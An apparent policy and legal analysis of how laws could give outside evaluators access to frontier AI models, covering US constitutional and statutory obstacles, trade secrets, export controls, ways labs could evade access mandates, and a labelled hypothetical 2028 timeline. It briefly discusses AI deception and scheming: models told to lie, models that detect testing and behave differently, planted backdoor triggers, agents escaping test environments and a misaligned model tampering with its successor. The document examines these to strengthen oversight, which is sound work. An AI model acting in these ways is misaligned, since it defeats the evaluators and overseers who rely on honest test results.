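
Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy concerns security flaws, so it may not cover a test of whether a model is biased or deceptive. It also does not stop companies from suing under the Act if they have lost at least $5,000.

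Copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, and one already covers security research. In 2024 researchers asked for another to cover studies of bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. The Copyright Office thought the research was valuable but found that the researchers' problems came mostly from terms of service and account bans, which a copyright exemption could not fix. It recommended refusing the request, and the Librarian agreed. The next exemptions are due in 2027.

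The Copyright Office was probably right about the cause. AI safety researchers are far less likely to be prosecuted than to have their accounts banned, which a lab can do in minutes without a judge. Facebook banned the New York University researchers' accounts in 2021. A useful safe harbour would therefore have to restrict bans as well as lawsuits, and give researchers a quick appeal to someone outside the company.

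US legislators have not taken up the idea of a safe harbour for outside researchers. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but neither it nor the laws in New York and Illinois contain such a safe harbour. The July FRONTIER bill would protect licensed IVOs from most claims if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. That would reassure their insurers, but it would not stop a lab from suing an IVO for publishing confidential information.

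### Why protection is not admission

A safe harbour limits what a lab can do to a researcher who already has access, but it does not oblige the lab to provide access, as a right of access would. In the test case, the evaluator has broken no rule, and it has no account to lose because the model is not public. Even a perfect safe harbour would not let it test the model.

This makes a safe harbour much easier to grant. The lab does not have to supply computing power, prepare a special version of the model or let anyone into the building. Nobody has to certify researchers in advance, since the protection can depend on how they behave. It could therefore cover a graduate student or an unpopular critic whom no lab or regulator would choose for deeper access. It would most help black-box studies of released models, and groups that depend on their accounts to use those models in their own safety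 work.

An access right would need some of the same protection. If a law forced a lab to give an evaluator access but left the lab's contract terms in force, the lab could comply and then sue the evaluator over the report.

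## What could strike down or hollow out an access mandate?

The US Constitution would probably allow Congress or a state to give outside evaluators access to frontier models, but it would limit how. A right to enter a lab's offices is the easiest kind to challenge. The safest way to defend it would be to make access a condition of a licence, but labs do not need a federal licence to build or sell a model. Congress could also override a state's law. Even a law that survived these challenges might achieve little if labs followed its wording but gave evaluators nothing useful.

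### Does forced entry take a lab's property?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. California used to let union organisers enter farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Two growers sued, and the Supreme Court held in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) that the rule took their property. Courts usually weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action when a law only restricts how owners use their property. That test does not apply to a right to enter, which is a taking even if the visits are brief, though brief visits reduce the compensation.

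A law that let certified researchers work inside a lab's offices would look rather like California's rule. The best defence of such a law is an exception in the same opinion, which lets the government require access in return for a permit, licence or registration if the access is connected to the permit's purpose and roughly proportionate to the risk. The Supreme Court gave inspections of drug makers and nuclear materials as examples. It said the organisers' visits did not qualify because they had nothing to do with any benefit the growers received or any risk to the public.

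Safety evaluators have much more in common with drug inspectors than with union organisers. But if the government grants no licence in exchange for access, a lab could argue that it gets nothing in return for letting evaluators in. The Court has also said that ordinary uses of property, such as selling raisins, are not a benefit the government can trade for access. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would provide such a licence for models a lab wants to release, but it would be a weaker basis for access to models a lab never means to sell.

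The scope of the exception is disputed. The Environmental, Natural Resources, & Energy Law Blog notes Justice Breyer's warning in dissent that the new rule might endanger food and preschool inspections. The majority replied that health and safety inspections "will generally not constitute takings".

Remote access involves no entry onto land, so *Cedar Point* applies to it less clearly. A lab could still argue that evaluators were occupying its servers, since the Court has found takings where laws made landlords accept cable television equipment and growers set aside raisins. That argument is weak for a few days of tests and stronger if a safety group wants a large share of the lab's computing, but the law could address it by requiring that the lab be paid for the computing. A lab would also have a weaker claim over a model it already sells, because the *Cedar Point* majority distinguished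 the farms from a shopping centre that welcomed 25,000 people a day.

A lab that won a takings claim would not necessarily end the access, because courts normally award money and leave the law in force when the owner can sue for compensation. The compensation would be small for six desks but could be enormous for a lab's most valuable secrets.

### Trade secrets

The leading case on secrets is about pesticides. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency to get its products registered. The law let the agency publish some of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications. The Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984) held that trade secrets are property, but that whether the government had taken them depended on what the law said when Monsanto handed them over:

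| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said | A taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing about whether the agency could disclose or use it | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The agency would protect trade secrets | Possibly |
| After September 1978 | The agency could disclose or use it within set limits | No |

For the last period, the Court reasoned that a company that knowingly submits data in return for a registration has not had it taken.

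*Monsanto* is the more natural precedent for remote access and for what embedded evaluators learn once they are inside, while *Cedar Point* governs their right to enter. A legislature that wanted to rely on *Monsanto* would announce the access duty before labs trained the covered models, and would promise only as much secrecy as it meant to keep. A registration scheme would also help, because it could give labs something valuable in return for access. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish each cigarette brand's ingredients, partly because the companies got nothing valuable in return.

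The first AI case on this question concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, claiming that the law takes its trade secrets. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a summary would reveal anything a competitor could copy. He also knows of no court that has treated the disclosure of a trade secret as an automatic taking, which is how the organisers' visits were treated.

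In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that the judge found xAI not likely to win its takings claim "based on the Complaint as pled". Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing xAI for resorting to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

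A lab resisting white-box access would have more specific evidence, because an evaluator who can see a model's design learns far more than a summary contains. But a trade secret remains protected when a lab shows it only to a few people who must keep it confidential. A law that gives evaluators access is therefore easier to defend on this point than one that makes labs publish the same material, which would destroy the secret.

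Evaluators could also be sued for disclosing what they find. A 2016 federal law lets the owner of a trade secret seek damages from someone who discloses it in breach of a duty of confidence, and ask a court to block the disclosure. The law protects individuals who report a suspected violation of law in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but not those who publish a report. An access law would have to state which findings an evaluator may publish without liability.

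Legislators can avoid most of these disputes by exempting trade secrets, as California's SB 53 does. Hattingh thinks this makes SB 53 safer in court but creates other problems. For example, a lab could label the most useful evidence a trade secret. The EU drug regulator's power to reject redactions would be a useful model for preventing this.

### Searches

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and it protects businesses as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. Refusing was punishable by up to six months in jail. The Court held that a hotel must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker whether the demand is lawful before being punished for refusing.

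The government needs less permission to inspect a closely regulated industry, because anyone who enters one expects official scrutiny. But the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: selling liquor, dealing in guns, mining and running car junkyards. It declined to add hotels, partly because running one poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare. The case that AI labs pose such a risk is stronger, especially since their own leaders warn of catastrophe. However, the oldest state law on frontier AI has been in force for less than a year, so it would be hard to call the industry closely regulated.

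A legislature could meet the *Patel* requirement fairly easily by giving a lab a few days to object before any penalty applies. Under a right modelled on the CREATES Act, the drug-sample law, only a court could order access, so the lab would already get a hearing. Daily fines that began before the hearing would be riskier. The Court suggested in *Patel* that police could guard a hotel's register while they waited for a decision. A judge could similarly order a lab to preserve the requested version of a model. Such an order would have helped the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who arrived after OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved.

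The Fourth Amendment could still apply if the law sent private evaluators. In 1989 the Supreme Court treated private railways' drug tests on their workers as government searches because federal rules required or strongly encouraged them. Embedded evaluators are the hardest case because they might look at anything on any day. Banks accept permanent supervisors under the laws that let them operate as banks, so Amodei's comparison to banks works best if labs also need permission to operate.

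### Making a company speak

Labs could also argue that an access law forces them to speak, contrary to the First Amendment. US courts use roughly three tests for compelled disclosure:

- The government can usually make a company state plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells, if the duty is justified and not too burdensome.
- Other rules on commercial speech must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary.
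- Most other compelled speech faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

Transparency laws for online platforms have done badly under these tests. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online services assess how their designs might expose children to harmful content. The next month, in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked part of another California law, which required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In both cases, the court thought the state was making companies give opinions on controversial subjects.

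xAI's case has gone better for the state so far. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that the judge treated the training-data summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. He applied the middle test and found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it probably would. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse him, and that the court had published no decision by 28 November.

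Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI in the appeal could reach beyond training data and affect SB 53. On the other side, a brief described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large companies control what the public can learn about their AI systems, and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

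The Ninth Circuit's 9 November decision on two California climate laws is the best guide to how it may rule on an access mandate. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) calls the decision a partial victory for the business groups that sued. According to *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It blocked mandatory reports on emissions from suppliers and customers, which a company can often only estimate. It also blocked mandatory reports on the financial risks of climate change, because these involve predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject. The ruling is preliminary, and the case continues.

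By the same reasoning, a state could probably require a lab to report its test results or how many times its agents escaped their test environment. A requirement that the lab publish a judgement on whether its models might cause a catastrophe would be harder to defend in court.

An access mandate is easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge than a disclosure mandate because the evaluator speaks, not the lab. In 2006 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that cut federal funds to universities whose law schools did not admit military recruiters on equal terms, reasoning that schools did not endorse the recruiters by hosting them. A lab might argue that its model's answers are the lab's own speech, but the model would be answering an evaluator's questions in a private test. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida also declined, at that point in a case, to treat a chatbot's output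 as protected speech. The law should let evaluators publish their own reports instead of making the lab publish their conclusions.

### Challenges in Europe

European courts have no equivalent of the *Cedar Point* rule. A lab would rely on its rights to property and to conduct a business, and the court would ask whether the law's interference with them was proportionate. In November 2025 the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's challenge to its designation as a very large platform under the Digital Services Act, in which Amazon objected to the resulting duties, including giving researchers access to data. The court accepted that the duties interfered with Amazon's business but found this justified by the risks such platforms pose to society. It also noted that researchers must meet strict security and confidentiality conditions. Amazon said it would appeal.

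The EU's directive on trade secrets also allows laws that require disclosure, in the public interest, to the public or to authorities. An EU access law would therefore have a good chance of surviving a court challenge, though a court might find white-box access more intrusive than access to platform data.

### Theft, copying and misuse

Judges and legislators may find security objections more persuasive than any constitutional argument, because a leak could harm the public as well as the lab. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts and rated the risks of different kinds of access. Google supported the project.

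The most serious risk is theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who has them can run the model. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft as high when an evaluator can read the weights and medium when the evaluator can only ask the model questions, because someone could still train a copy on the answers (distillation). They consider the ability to change a model the riskiest type of access overall, because an intruder could remove safeguards or insert hidden behaviour. A safeguard-minimised version adds the risk that an evaluator, or someone with a stolen password, might use it to plan an attack without stealing the weights.

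There is little evidence on how often any of this happens. The clearest leak through research access came in early 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the model soon appeared on a file-sharing network. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled its models, but through the interface OpenAI sells to customers rather than research access. Similarly, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its ordinary coding tool to attack at least 17 organisations. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they list are hypothetical and that their ratings are only indicative.

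The LLaMA leak is a strong argument against sending evaluators a copy of a model, but a much weaker one against letting them test it on the lab's computers. The proposed precautions include preventing anyone from exporting the weights, screening evaluators' staff, recording their sessions and making their passwords expire automatically. An evaluator working under these precautions would probably add little to the risk a lab already takes with its own employees. However, recording sessions lets the lab see which tests the evaluator runs, and the lab could adjust the model to pass them.

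A broadly worded security exception could still nullify the right of access. A lab might reject every evaluator as insufficiently secure, or demand precautions that only a large consultancy could afford. A rule like the Digital Services Act's, which requires a platform that objects to a request to propose an alternative, would limit that.

### Researchers from other countries

Export controls could exclude some researchers even if a lab wanted to admit them. Under US rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The lab may need a licence, depending on the technology and the country. Permanent residents and people granted asylum are exempt.

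In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it said it would not enforce the rule. Other controls, such as those on technology with military uses, could still apply to parts of a lab's work. A foreign researcher who only sends questions to a model normally receives no controlled software, though a model without safeguards might reveal controlled information about weapons. White-box access is more likely to need a licence. The rules do not cover information that is already public, but an evaluator's plan to publish a report about a lab's confidential code does not make the code public.

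These rules could also obstruct the European Commission's power to demand a model's source code. If the code were controlled, a US lab might need the US government's permission to comply with the Commission's demand.

Labs might also exclude more people than export rules require. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had wrongly cited those rules to avoid hiring refugees and people granted asylum. The department dropped the case in 2025. An access law could require a lab to name the export control it relies on and apply promptly for a licence, though the government could still refuse one.

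### Could Congress cancel a state's law?

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, so the task force must show that the law violates the Constitution or a federal statute.

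Companies can bring constitutional challenges themselves. According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), xAI sued Colorado over its AI law in April 2026. A lab might argue that one state cannot set the rules for models sold across the country. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

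A more likely danger is a federal law that only required labs to publish safety reports and forbade states to require anything more. Labs can reasonably argue for a single national rule, because complying with dozens of different access procedures would be expensive. But if that rule contained no access right, evaluators would lose any that states had created. Supporters of access would need a clause that let states keep stronger rights.

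### Obeying the wording only

A lab that lost in court, or never sued, could still make its compliance nearly worthless. Some ways of doing this leave better evidence than others:

| What the lab does | What would reveal it | Could a court detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delays access until after release | Dates of the request, the access and the launch | Easily |
| Charges a prohibitive price | Invoices, computing costs, other evaluators' prices | Usually |
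| Leaves filters on or sets very low usage limits | Records of blocked requests | Usually |
| Supplies an older model | The lab's internal records of its models | Yes, if it can see the records |
| Supplies a slightly weakened model | The same tests run on the version staff use | Only with expert help |
| Answers questions slowly or unhelpfully | Emails and evaluators' complaints | Rarely |

Delay is easy to prove but hard to remedy, because once a model has launched, a judge cannot give an evaluator the pre-launch access they missed. A CREATES-style right, with short deadlines, daily penalties and cost-based prices, would deter both delay and overcharging better than a later lawsuit.

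A lab may even be able to supply an older model legally if the law is vague. Under a duty to provide "the model", it could offer last month's version, or claim that its newest system is a research prototype the law doesn't cover. A CREATES-style right would therefore cover whatever model the lab's own staff are using. The lab could then record a digital fingerprint of that model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and an auditor could check the code against the version the evaluator received. The fingerprint would not show whether the lab had put an extra filter in front of the model or reduced the computation it uses to reason before answering.

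Meta has already had one version of a model tested and released another. In April 2025 it entered an experimental version of Llama 4 in a popular public ranking, where it did better than the version people could download. The site that ran the ranking said Meta should have made clear that the model was customised to appeal to voters. People could compare the two versions because Meta had released one of them. An evaluator testing an unreleased model can't make that comparison unless the lab also lets the evaluator run some tests on the version its staff use.

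Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The company sold these cars in the United States for about six years before the government publicly accused it of the deception in 2015. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent check for an AI model would be to repeat some tests, without warning, on the system that staff use every day.

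## What would an enforceable access right have to say?

An enforceable access right would have to specify who qualifies, which models they can request, what level of access they get, who pays, what they may publish and what happens if the lab refuses. The CREATES-style right sketched earlier has a request procedure, deadlines and penalties, but it does not specify the level of access. That is the hardest clause to write because the evidence suggests that different tests need different levels of access.

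A statute, a consent decree and a contract would share most of these clauses. A statute would also have to name the body that certifies evaluators. A decree would have to let evaluators enforce it and be precise enough to support a contempt order. A contract would need an arbitrator with the power to order access.

### Who qualifies, and for which models

A public body should certify evaluators in advance, as in the CREATES-style right. It could start from the Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard once the gaps in that standard on job offers and past consulting are filled.

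A rule on evaluators' funding is harder to write. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public reports on frontier models and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators worked with multiple labs, and some had funding from developers they helped evaluate. Banning all lab money would shrink this small pool further. A more workable rule would require every evaluator to publish its funders and bar it from using the access right against a lab that funds it.

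The right should begin when a lab's staff start using a model in their work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also tamper with its successor while still inside the company. Evaluators cannot request access to a model they don't know about, so the lab would have to notify the public body, which could tell certified evaluators in confidence. The lab should also keep a copy of each tested version so that others can repeat the tests.

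Evaluators also need enough time. The EU Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 in 2025. Evaluators usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones in a few weeks or less. A lab may change the model during a longer test, so evaluators should get a few extra days with the final version.

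### What Goyal, Cen and Ho measured

Goyal and colleagues tested how much access an audit needs by training small neural networks, called probes, as auditors. They varied access by giving a probe only the model's output at first, then the scores or probabilities behind it, then the model's hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. They varied data by changing the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power by changing the size of the probe. They ran each combination 64 times.

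| Audit task | Models audited | Queries or transcripts | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect a developer passing off the answer to a different query | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

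In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, which can range from 0 to 1. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries, a large probe could estimate the gap accurately from the model's outputs alone. An auditor could therefore use more queries and computing power instead of white-box access.

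That exchange failed in the second task, where a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how often they rated a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's final prediction stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, and the first hidden layer another 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model made little difference.

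The third task used large language models. A user asked each model whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told it either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and got wrong a statement it otherwise got right. Seeing the hidden layer nearest the output improved the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Extra transcripts could replace part of that access but not all of it:

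| What the probe had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Mistral was an exception, because deeper layers kept improving detection and extra transcripts could make up for missing layers. Even with the most access and data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when the probes were tested on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. For one kind, where a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, more access made detection worse, perhaps because the probes had fitted peculiarities of their training examples.

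These results are a reason not to give every evaluator the same access. A law could guarantee many queries for fairness tests and access to at least one hidden layer for deception tests. One layer should be only the minimum, because the study included no frontier models and most of the lies it tested were ones the models had been told to tell. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to the public interface did not.

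The study measured computing power by the size of the auditor's own probe, so a legislator cannot use it to determine how much of a lab's computing power an evaluator needs.

### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access that a law could use as a starting point, each including everything in the one before.

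| Level | Access to the model | Information from the lab | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Queries, raw chains of thought, versions without refusals or filters | System prompt, outline of training data, safeguards in place | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, filters' responses | How the lab ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | Large gains in ability |
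| AL3, white-box | Full view of internal workings, more flexible fine-tuning | Full internal test reports, detailed make-up of training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

The evaluator in the test case is asking for a model with its safeguards minimised, which is included in AL1, the lowest access level. Charnock and colleagues think the EU Code already requires about that much access before release, although they accept that the Code leaves room for disagreement. They also think labs could offer AL2 now without serious security risks. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

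A law could make AL2 the default and let an evaluator request particular AL3 tools by explaining which question those tools would answer. One good reason for a request would be signs that the model detects when it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could then behave well during the test and differently afterwards, a problem that more queries may not solve.

### Security and cost

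Security rules should match the level of access. Hurel and colleagues separate permission to read a model's internal workings from permission to change them. Someone looking for signs of lying might need only to read one hidden layer, so the lab could withhold permission to change the model. They also recommend giving people only the access their task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. Organisations forget to close accounts and folders. For example, a contractor working for Anthropic left guidance on which websites to use for fine-tuning in a folder that anyone could open, though there was no evidence of misuse.

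The same researchers sort security measures into technical, procedural and contractual ones, and assign each to the lab, the evaluator or both. A law should do the same, because otherwise a lab could make a small non-profit responsible for protecting systems that only the lab controls. Most testing could take place on the lab's computers, with a secure room on its premises for the most sensitive documents.

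The lab should not be able to use these arrangements to learn the tests in advance. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments. A system that hid the evaluator's questions from the lab and the model's weights from the evaluator would meet both sides' main objections. But Charnock and colleagues caution that such privacy tools still need to become more efficient for very large computations.

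A non-profit might also win access but be unable to afford the computing. A levy on labs could pay for a fixed amount of computing for each test, at cost, which would avoid the pricing disputes common under FRAND promises. The evaluator would pay the same rate for anything beyond that amount. The law should also set a minimum query rate, since a lab could make a reliable result impossible by limiting an evaluator to a few queries an hour. Large safety projects that use the models would need a separate budget, because one project could consume the money for dozens of evaluations.

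### Small stand-in models

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that labs publish a small "analog" of each frontier model they release. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, and the lab would train it on the same data and to imitate the larger model. The lab would have to make it available for anyone to download within one to three months of the frontier model's release. A lab that failed to publish one could face fines or a temporary ban on releasing further models.

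Publicly releasing a smaller model related to a frontier model would give every graduate student white-box access to it, with no application or confidentiality agreement. The proposal depends on whether safety findings carry over from small models to large ones, and some do. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, then found an adjustment to the model's internal workings that almost stopped the trigger from working. When they translated the adjustment for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, it reduced the trigger's success rate from about 100% to below 5%. Another study transferred adjustments from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. All of these models are much smaller than frontier models.

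The cost estimate also looks optimistic. Upadhyay and colleagues put the cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters at $92,759, about 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget. They acknowledge that, with the same training data, cost should fall roughly in proportion to model size, which would put the analog at 0.5% to 5% of that budget. But they expect labs to save money by reusing data and infrastructure. Even the higher figure might be worth paying for the research it made possible.

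Stand-ins would be most useful for developing methods that evaluators then try on the full model. They would not replace access in the test case, because a small model may lack the dangerous ability the evaluator is looking for and would not be available until after the release.

### A few insiders or many outsiders?

A lab can reasonably admit fewer people as the access gets deeper. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends starting with how a lab monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. Outsiders can hardly judge the first two through an interface. The paper explains that people inside the lab can test how safety systems work together, which matters because some weaknesses appear only when two systems interact.

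However, members of a small group may share the same blind spots and come to depend on the lab's goodwill. Outside researchers are more independent, can try many more ideas, and can check one another's results. But they usually cannot see an unreleased model or tell whether the version they receive is the one the lab's staff use.

Goyal and colleagues' results suggest a division of labour. Independent researchers could do most of the fairness testing with generous black-box access. Embedded evaluators should look for deception and check that the lab is giving everyone else the real model, because in the second task the outputs alone gave no sign of a swapped answer. These evaluators could also publish tests that are safe to share, so that outsiders could repeat them after the model's release.

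A law could therefore reserve embedded places at each lab for two or three organisations, rotate those organisations every couple of years, and give every certified evaluator at least AL1 access before release. Newcomers would need time to learn a lab's systems, but rotation would make it harder for a lab to get comfortable with one team.

### Publishing the findings and getting an answer

Evaluators should be able to publish their conclusions, the terms of their access and what they could not examine. Apollo Research has already negotiated part of this. It announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work.

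An access right also needs to limit what labs can cut from reports, since Anthropic removed most of what METR found informative from its October report. A lab should have to justify each cut on one of a few listed grounds, such as that the details would help someone steal the model or build a weapon. An independent reviewer would settle disagreements, and the public body would receive the full text. If the lab missed the deadline for objecting, the evaluator could publish. GovAI proposes that embedded evaluators report in detail at least every quarter, so that problems could not stay hidden for a year during a long project.

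Publishing a safety finding does not ensure that the lab will act on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the lab had not publicly linked a specific and proportionate response to the finding. The paper also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of a wider set of 211 safety findings, but only one case involved binding action.

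The labs may have done better than that, because a company that quietly fixed a problem, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not responding. Even so, the public has little evidence that outside evaluations regularly change what labs do. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair warning against treating access as the goal. An evaluator can have access for months and still lack the data to support a firm conclusion, and a lab can still leave a firm conclusion unanswered.

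An access right should therefore require the lab to answer each serious finding in writing, describing a fix or explaining why it does not plan one. The evaluator should then be able to test any fix. The Belfer researchers similarly called for formal duties on response, repair and follow-up after comparing AI with industries such as food, drugs and transport.

### Disputes and sanctions

A court would be too slow for most disputes about access. A technically qualified arbitrator could decide within a week, and the lab would have to comply while it appealed. The arbitrator would need the power to order a compromise, such as testing on the lab's premises when the lab doubts the security of the evaluator's office.

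Daily fines should start once the lab has had a chance to be heard. Every day of delay should also add a day to the testing period, so that the lab gains nothing by stalling. If the lab releases the model before the tests are finished, it should have to disclose that prominently in its safety report. The public body should be able to bring a case itself if the evaluator prefers not to.

The law would also need penalties for evaluators. An evaluator that broke the security rules could lose its certificate and have to pay for the damage. The law should not penalize mistaken conclusions reached in good faith, because evaluators would then avoid reporting anything uncertain.

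### The test case under these terms

Suppose a law with these clauses is in force in 2028. Every date, sum and deadline below is invented. A lab's staff have begun using a new model, including a version with minimal safeguards, and the lab plans to release the ordinary version on 15 May.

| Date in 2028 | What happens | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March | The lab notifies the public body, which tells certified evaluators | Notice within two days of first internal use |
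| 10 March | The evaluator requests AL2 access to the safeguard-minimised version, a view of one hidden layer, and $300,000 of computing | Request names the tests and the security arrangements |
| 14 March | The lab refuses, saying the evaluator's office is not secure enough | Answer within seven days |
| 21 March | An arbitrator orders testing at the lab, on the lab's computers | Decision within five working days |
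| 24 March | The lab provides access | Access within 14 days of the request |
| 21 April | Testing ends | 20 full working days |
| 28 April | The evaluator sends its draft to the lab and the public body | One week to write up |
| 12 May | The lab proposes redactions | Ten working days |
| 19 May | The arbitrator rules on disputed cuts and the evaluator publishes | Decision within five working days |
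| 16 June | The lab answers each serious finding in writing | Four weeks |

The levy pays for the computing, and the evaluator pays its own staff. If the lab had held out until 3 April, it would have owed $10 million at $1 million a day, and testing would have run until 1 May.

The evaluator cannot take away a copy of the model, and it would have to make a separate request to see more of the model's internal workings. It also cannot stop the lab from releasing the model on 15 May, four days before the report comes out. But by then the lab and the public body would have had the draft for more than two weeks, and the public body could act on it if another law gave it the power.
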